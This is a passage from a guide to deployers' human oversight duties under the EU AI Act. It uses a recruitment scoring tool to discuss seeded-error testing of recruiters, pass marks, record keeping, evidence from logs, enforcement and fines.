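With p = 0.8, n = 30 and z = 1.96, this becomes (0.864 ± 0.157) ÷ 1.128, or about 63% to 90%. Using 120 seeded errors would cost four times as much and narrow the interval to between 72% and 86%.

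Neither the AI Act nor the EU provisions on certifying screeners and projecting threat images set a minimum detection rate. Baum and Laux explain that such thresholds are difficult to set because there is no ground truth for "safe enough" and because the effectiveness of oversight depends on a combination of technical, individual and contextual factors.

A round figure such as 80% is hard to justify as a pass mark. A recruiter who catches 80% of errors on average would score below 24 out of 30 about two times in five. If the company required her whole confidence interval to lie above 80%, she would need 29 out of 30, and even someone who catches 90% of errors would reach that score less than one time in five.

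The company can instead start from the purpose of oversight. At the least, its decisions should contain fewer mistakes with the recruiter than if it had followed the scores. If 5% of scores are wrong and she overturns 2% of the correct ones, she must catch more than 38% of the errors for this to be true. A result of 18 out of 30 has an interval of about 42% to 75%, all of it above 38%. Someone whose true catch rate is 80% would score below 18 about three times in a thousand, while someone whose rate is 40%, like recruiter A, would reach 18 about one time in 50.

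The company therefore sets the minimum at 18 errors caught. Recruiters who catch fewer work without the scores until they have had more training and passed a new test. Those who catch 18 to 23 keep using the scores but get extra practice. Anyone who misses most of one serious type of error also gets extra practice, whatever her total.

This minimum depends on the false override rate, which the company estimates from the second readings of her overrides. If she overturns 4% of correct scores, she has to catch more than 76% of the wrong ones to correct more errors than she introduces. The company must recalculate the minimum when the tool's error rate changes.

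The calculation justifies only a minimum pass mark. A recruiter who catches 60% still misses 24 of every 60 wrong scores, and an authority could reasonably expect better where the consequences are serious. The company should also check that she decides better with the scores than without them, as it did in training. But a company that wrote down this reasoning before the test can explain its pass mark, which it could not do if it had copied the number from an airport.

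Small deployers will struggle to get a useful result for each person. If an office manager catches eight of ten seeded errors, the confidence interval for her detection rate runs from 49% to 94%. Her firm could combine her results from several tests or ask the vendor for ready-made cases. The example company has the same problem with agency recruiters who stay for only a month, so it combines their results to judge the training and relies on the competence profile to judge each recruiter.

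### Where the results can mislead

Recruiters take extra care when they know about the test cases, and if the company always uses them, real applicants benefit from that care too. A test that stops after three months may overstate how careful recruiters are during the rest of the year. The company can also compare reading times, since a recruiter who spends 14 minutes on each invented application and nine on each real one has probably learned to tell them apart.

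Seeded errors resemble only failures that someone has already thought of, so the lead overseer still needs her random samples of real applications. The test is also easier than the job in one respect, because the company drops every case on which the senior recruiters disagree. Where they agree, they may share a prejudice, and recruiters who also hold it would then score better. Seeding limits the test to cases where the company can defend an answer, but doesn't solve the problem Laux and Ruschemeier describe, the lack of a right answer.

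Some failures show up only across many applications. To test whether the lead overseer notices them, a colleague could lower one group's scores in a copy of the monthly figures and give it to her. He should also give her figures for months in which nothing is wrong.

Recruiters' individual test results are personal data under the GDPR, so the company needs a legal ground for collecting them and must tell recruiters what it collects and why. Consent is a weak ground because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. National employment law may require more. In Germany, for example, works councils have a right of co-determination over technical systems that monitor employees' performance, so a company with a works council would need its agreement before inserting any test cases.

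The example company agrees the rules with its staff in advance. Individual results go to the recruiter and the lead overseer, who use them to decide on training and whether the recruiter may work with the scores. Managers see only group results, and nobody uses the results to set pay. A recruiter may challenge the agreed answer to a test case. If she is right, the company removes the case from everyone's results.

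## Keeping records and answering an inspection

An inspector who visits the example company will rely mainly on its written records, because she will not have watched its recruiters at work. The records the Act requires deployers to keep are few, and none of them proves that an overseer was competent or had authority.

### What the Act requires a deployer to keep

Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, to the extent that they control those logs. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless EU or national law provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to Article 26(6).

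The deployer has to keep only the logs it controls. If the vendor hosts the tool and deletes its logs after 90 days, the deployer might argue that it had none to keep, but it would have little to show an inspector. The purchase contract should therefore give the deployer its own copy of the logs.

Six months is a short time to keep recruitment logs, because the company tests its overseers only once a year and a rejected applicant may complain late. The logs also contain personal data, so the company cannot keep them forever. After checking with its data protection officer, it keeps them for a year and then only monthly totals.

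The example company does not need the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires of public bodies and some private firms. A city council that bought the same recruitment tool would have to write one and update it when the arrangements change. Under Article 27(1)(e), the council would have to describe how it implements the oversight measures in the instructions for use. It could do this accurately without naming any overseer, so the assessment is weak evidence of anyone's competence.

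Other duties produce records even where the Act does not require the company to keep them. Article 26(11) requires the company to tell applicants that it uses the tool on them, and Article 26(5) requires it to report certain risks and incidents. Keeping a dated copy of each notice or report is the easiest way to show that the company sent it.

Article 26(2) does not prescribe any form of proof, so the company can comply without a certificate, a register of overseers or a signed mandate. But if it has nothing in writing, its case will depend on how well a recruiter answers questions during an inspection.

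### What each item in the file can prove

A prudent company would keep seven items on its overseers. The Act requires only the logs.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Who held the role, and from when | That she did the work |
| Competence profile, with results | What she could do on the day of the test | What she can do after two years of following scores |
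| Training record | That she attended, and what the course covered | That she learned it |
| Mandate | Which powers the company gave her | That her manager lets her use them |
| Staffing calculation | How much time the company planned for each application | How much time she had |
| Decision logs | Who clicked what, and when | That she read the application first |
| Seeded-error results | How many known errors she caught | Whether she would catch an error nobody had thought of |

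An organisation chart is weaker than any of these, because it shows only that a post exists.

The company can fill many of the gaps by keeping related records together. It keeps the mandate with a list of overrides and what managers did about each one, and the staffing calculation with the times at which recruiters opened and closed applications. A long reading time proves little, because a recruiter can leave an application open without reading it, but a reading time of four seconds suggests that she did not review it properly.

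The company also dates every record, notes which version of the scoring model it concerns, and never overwrites an old result. The dates are needed because a test that a recruiter passed in May does not show that she was competent when she approved a rejection in March.

The company is better off recording bad test results, even though authorities may use them as evidence. Without results, it has little to support its claim that its overseers are competent. Article 99(7) also directs authorities to consider negligence, cooperation and the operator's own measures when they decide on a fine. A company that finds a weakness in May and retrains the recruiter in June is therefore better placed than one that never tested.

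The company promised its recruiters that only they and the lead overseer would see individual test results. An authority can demand those results, so the agreement with staff needs an exception for authorities, and the recruiters should know about it before they take the test.

### When a log cannot support a finding

Janssen (July 2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log may satisfy the recording duty and still be useless as evidence of oversight. The argument covers yes-or-no findings about particular events, such as whether a person could have intervened before a system acted. The report is about AI agents, but the argument also applies to a scoring tool.

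Janssen's criterion requires a record to link each event to the relevant legal category, which Janssen calls typing. The record must also contain the relation the answer depends on, such as who had authority at that moment. A log that lacks either can raise a suspicion but cannot establish the finding.

Suppose the example tool logs that it displayed a score of 31 at 14:02:10 and that user 7 confirmed a rejection at 14:02:14. An inspector wants to know whether a human could have stopped the rejection. The log does not show whether user 7 was an overseer, whether her account could override scores that day, or when the rejection email was sent. If the email was sent at 14:02:11, her click had no effect. If the log also recorded these three facts, the inspector could use it to answer the question.

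The criterion is close to true by definition, because nobody can prove a fact from a record that omits it. It is useful because it identifies what ordinary logs tend to omit. Janssen acknowledges that it would be trivial if companies' records already contained these details, and plans an experiment to test this. Three expert panels would judge the same cases, one using plain logs, one using logs that also trace where information came from, and one using records with both typing and relations. If the panel with plain logs did as well as the panel with full records, the criterion would be false or trivial. The report gives no results yet.

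Janssen does not claim that the Act requires such records, or that having them is enough. A complete record can still be false, and the criterion excludes questions about patterns of behaviour, such as fairness. The criterion therefore helps with authority more than with competence. An inspector may find the missing facts elsewhere in the file, such as in a dated list of access rights. The company should still ask the vendor to log these facts, because matching separate records for one applicant is slow and easy to get wrong.

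### Whether anyone can observe effective oversight

Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (September 2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that regulators and customers can see that a person was appointed or trained, but cannot verify whether that person would overturn a wrong output. As evidence that such procedures are a poor guide, Bauer cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

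Bauer's alternative is for a firm that sells human review of AI outputs to promise its customers money whenever its reviewers fail. If the promise is large enough, only a firm with capable reviewers can afford to make it, so customers learn which firms are good. Customers cannot prove every failure, so if a failure costs a customer v and she can prove it with probability θ, the firm must promise at least v/θ. For example, a loss of €10,000 that she can prove half the time requires a promise of at least €20,000.

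Courts may refuse to enforce a sum far above the loss, because they regard it as a penalty. The model therefore asks what multiple of the loss, m, people will expect courts to enforce. It makes three main assumptions:

- Contracts promise the highest multiple the law might allow, 1 + λ, and a court either enforces all of it or awards only the actual loss.
- A court enforces all of it only if such a promise could distinguish good firms from bad ones at the multiple people currently expect. If the firm has enough money to pay, this means that m must be at least 1/θ.
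- Cases differ in how easily customers can prove a failure, and proof is never certain.

If F(m) is the share of cases in which m is high enough, the average multiple that courts enforce is:

D(m) = 1 + λF(m)

In Bauer's figures for England, λ is 3 and the turning point for expectations is 1.77 times the loss. If people expect courts to enforce twice the loss, courts enforce 2.38 times the loss on average, so expectations rise and eventually reach 4. If people expect 1.5 times the loss, courts enforce only about 1.02 times, and expectations fall to 1, where no promise can show which firms are good. A long enough period without insurance could push expectations below the turning point, and they would not recover when the insurance came back.

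A computer has checked the core proofs but not the assumptions. The result depends mostly on the assumption about courts, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted the upkeep of reviewers' skills as a reason to enforce a larger payment. The result is also fragile, because the turning point would disappear if courts enforced accepted promises only at the multiple that people expected rather than the full amount in the contract. Bauer calibrated the figures from legal sources and an earlier model instead of estimating them from data.

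The starting point is also too strong. The study of clinicians shows that qualified people follow wrong advice, but also that researchers can measure how often. A company can measure some of the same ability with seeded errors. Bauer's doubt still applies if an inspector sees only the final score, because the company chose the test cases and could have chosen easy ones, so the inspector should ask to see them.

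The model fits the example company poorly. Its recruiters are employees, and the people harmed by their mistakes are applicants, who have no contract that promises them a competent review. It fits a deployer that buys oversight from an outside firm better. That deployer could ask for a promise to pay for missed errors, in addition to test results. (The payments in the model are contractual and separate from the Act's fines. Bauer also runs a compliance advisory firm.)

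### Who inspects, and with what powers

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 26. Financial supervisors generally enforce it for banks and insurers, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for EU institutions.

The Digital Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive power over some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This power covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. The AI Office might therefore supervise the example company's vendor while a national authority inspects the company.

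The general EU regulation on market surveillance gives authorities, at a minimum, the power to demand documents and data, visit without warning, enter business premises, order corrections and impose penalties. Member states may require a court's approval for some of these steps. The AI Act lets authorities use these powers over deployers too, and allows remote inspections.

Before deciding against a company, an authority must normally give it at least ten working days to respond. The company's right to respond does not delay an inspection. If the authority finds that a risky system breaches the Act, it can allow no more than 15 working days for corrections. The company's seeded-error test takes three months, so the company cannot wait for an inspector to arrive before starting one.

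Anyone, including a rejected applicant, can complain to the authority under Article 85. Equality bodies can obtain a deployer's documents through the authority when they need them for their work.

The law firm DLA Piper expected national authorities to act on Article 4 from 2 August 2026 (*AI Literacy: Questions & Answers*, 2025). Article 26 follows in December 2027, or in early 2028 for the example company. Not every country was ready. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) found in April that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law in place. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point by March, seven months after the deadline.

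Germany has since passed its law, which took effect in late July. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) explains that the Bundesnetzagentur is responsible wherever no more specific authority is. The Bundesnetzagentur would inspect the example company if it were German. Simmons & Simmons criticises the law for having no binding way to settle disagreements between authorities, so a bank and a retailer might get different answers about the same kind of overseer.

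### Fines under Article 26 and Article 4

Article 99(4) sets the maximum fine for breaching Article 26, which includes the duty to choose competent overseers. The maximum is for the worst cases, and national authorities can also issue warnings.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Article 26, deployers' duties | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover |
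| Article 27, impact assessment | Depends on national law: €50,000 in Germany |
| Article 4, AI literacy | Depends on national law, except where the AI Office is in charge |

Where the table gives two amounts, the higher is the maximum fine for a large company and the lower is the maximum for a small or medium-sized firm. The Digital Omnibus extended the lower limit to "small mid-caps", the next size up. A large company with a turnover of €400 million could pay up to €15 million for breaching Article 26, while a ten-person firm with a turnover of €2 million could pay up to €60,000. A firm that writes a missing competence profile just before an inspection and backdates it risks the fine for misleading information.

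Good records can also reduce a fine. German courts have treated an effective compliance system as a reason for leniency, but Simmons & Simmons note that the new law excludes the provisions behind those rulings. Operators should still be able to make the argument under Article 99(7)(g), which directs authorities to consider an operator's technical and organisational measures.

Lawyers disagree about whether companies can be penalised for breaching Article 4. *Compulsory or optional?*, by the law firm CMS, describes the article as an appeal to companies and says that a breach carries no penalty. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, points out that Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for infringements of the Act, so a breach may have consequences where national rules provide for them. CMS is right that the list of fines in Article 99(4) omits Article 4, but Ius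 Laboris has the better reading because Article 99(1) covers "any infringement" and Article 4 is worded as a duty.

A company has to check its own country's law. The German law lists further offences with fines of up to €50,000. Simmons & Simmons's examples include a missing impact assessment but not poor AI literacy, so a German company should read the full list in section 15 before deciding whether poor AI literacy is one of the offences.

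The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office, where it is in charge, fine a company up to the Article 26 maximum for breaching any applicable provision, even one that Article 99(4) leaves out. A developer that uses its own model and system could face a fine of up to 3% of turnover over AI literacy, while a national authority might have no power to fine the developer's customers for the same failing.

Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so some may face no fines. Germany does not fine them, although Simmons & Simmons question whether the Act permits this.

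Article 26 does not apply yet, so no authority can have fined a deployer under it. The first enforcement under the powers that began in August 2026 concerned other duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September about safety, security and copyright. Data protection law is a closer guide to how a court might treat an oversight file. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with the drivers because Uber had not shown that its staff played more than a symbolic part in the decisions.

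### When the vendor's design is to blame

Suppose the vendor updates the example tool in June 2028 without telling anyone. The tool now emails a rejection to every applicant who scores below 20 as soon as it has scored them, and recruiters cannot hold or withdraw the email. About 12 people a day receive a rejection that nobody read before it was sent. Even competent overseers cannot override these outputs.

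The vendor has probably breached Article 14, and it faces the same maximum fine as a deployer that breaches Article 26. The Act has no formula for dividing blame, so each company is responsible for its own duties. The example company's position depends on what it knew and what it did next.

For the first few days, the company has a good defence. It chose competent people and gave them authority, and the vendor took away their means of using it. An authority considering a fine would have to consider the company's degree of responsibility. The defence would be weaker if the company had ignored a notice about the update.

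Once a recruiter discovers the problem, the company has reason to think that the tool endangers applicants' rights, so it must suspend the tool and report the problem under Article 26(5). If it keeps using the tool because September is coming, the company itself is in breach. It cannot blame the vendor's design, because it now knows about the design and has chosen to rely on it.

If the company switched on automatic rejections itself, against the instructions for use, it would have breached Article 26(1). If the change counted as a substantial modification, Article 25 would make the company the provider, and so responsible for Article 14 as well.

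Article 25(4) requires a provider to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its system's components, but it does not cover the contract between a vendor and its customers. The company should therefore write its own terms, including notice of every update, the right to refuse or reverse updates, and access to the logs. It can also ask the vendor to cover its losses, but none of these terms transfers the company's duty to assign competent overseers.

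### A mock inspection

In September 2028 a recruiter rejects an applicant who scored 22 and had taken a year of parental leave. The applicant complains in November, and an inspector arrives unannounced to ask the company five questions.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversaw this score, and how did you know she was competent? | An organisation chart and a certificate from a two-hour AI course | Her appointment and her result for each line of the competence profile, all dated before September |
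| Could she have invited the applicant? | The screen has an override button | The signed mandate, her access rights that day, a log showing that the rejection waited for her, and 12 earlier overrides that no manager reversed |
| Did she have time to read the application? | The annual staffing plan, which allows ten minutes for each | The hours recruiters actually worked in September, and her log for the day: 27 applications, with this one open for nine minutes |
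| Would she have noticed a wrong score? | She overrides 3.9% of scores | In spring she caught 24 of 30 seeded errors, but only one of the five involving parental leave. After retraining she caught eight of ten new ones |
| What did you do about applicants she had already rejected? | Nobody else has complained | A colleague reread all 31 applications with a parental leave gap that she had rejected, and the company invited four of the applicants to interview |

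The strong answer about wrong scores includes an embarrassing test result. It is still more convincing than an answer with a perfect result, because it shows that the test was hard enough to find a weakness and that the company acted on it. The inspector might reasonably ask why the recruiter kept working with the scores before her retraining, and the company should be able to answer that too.

To judge whether the recruiter was right about this applicant, the inspector has to read the application and the reason she wrote down when she rejected it, since none of these answers shows that she was right. A note that the applicant lacked a licence the job requires would support her decision. But if she wrote "gap in CV", the company may well have discriminated against the applicant, and the rest of the file is no defence.
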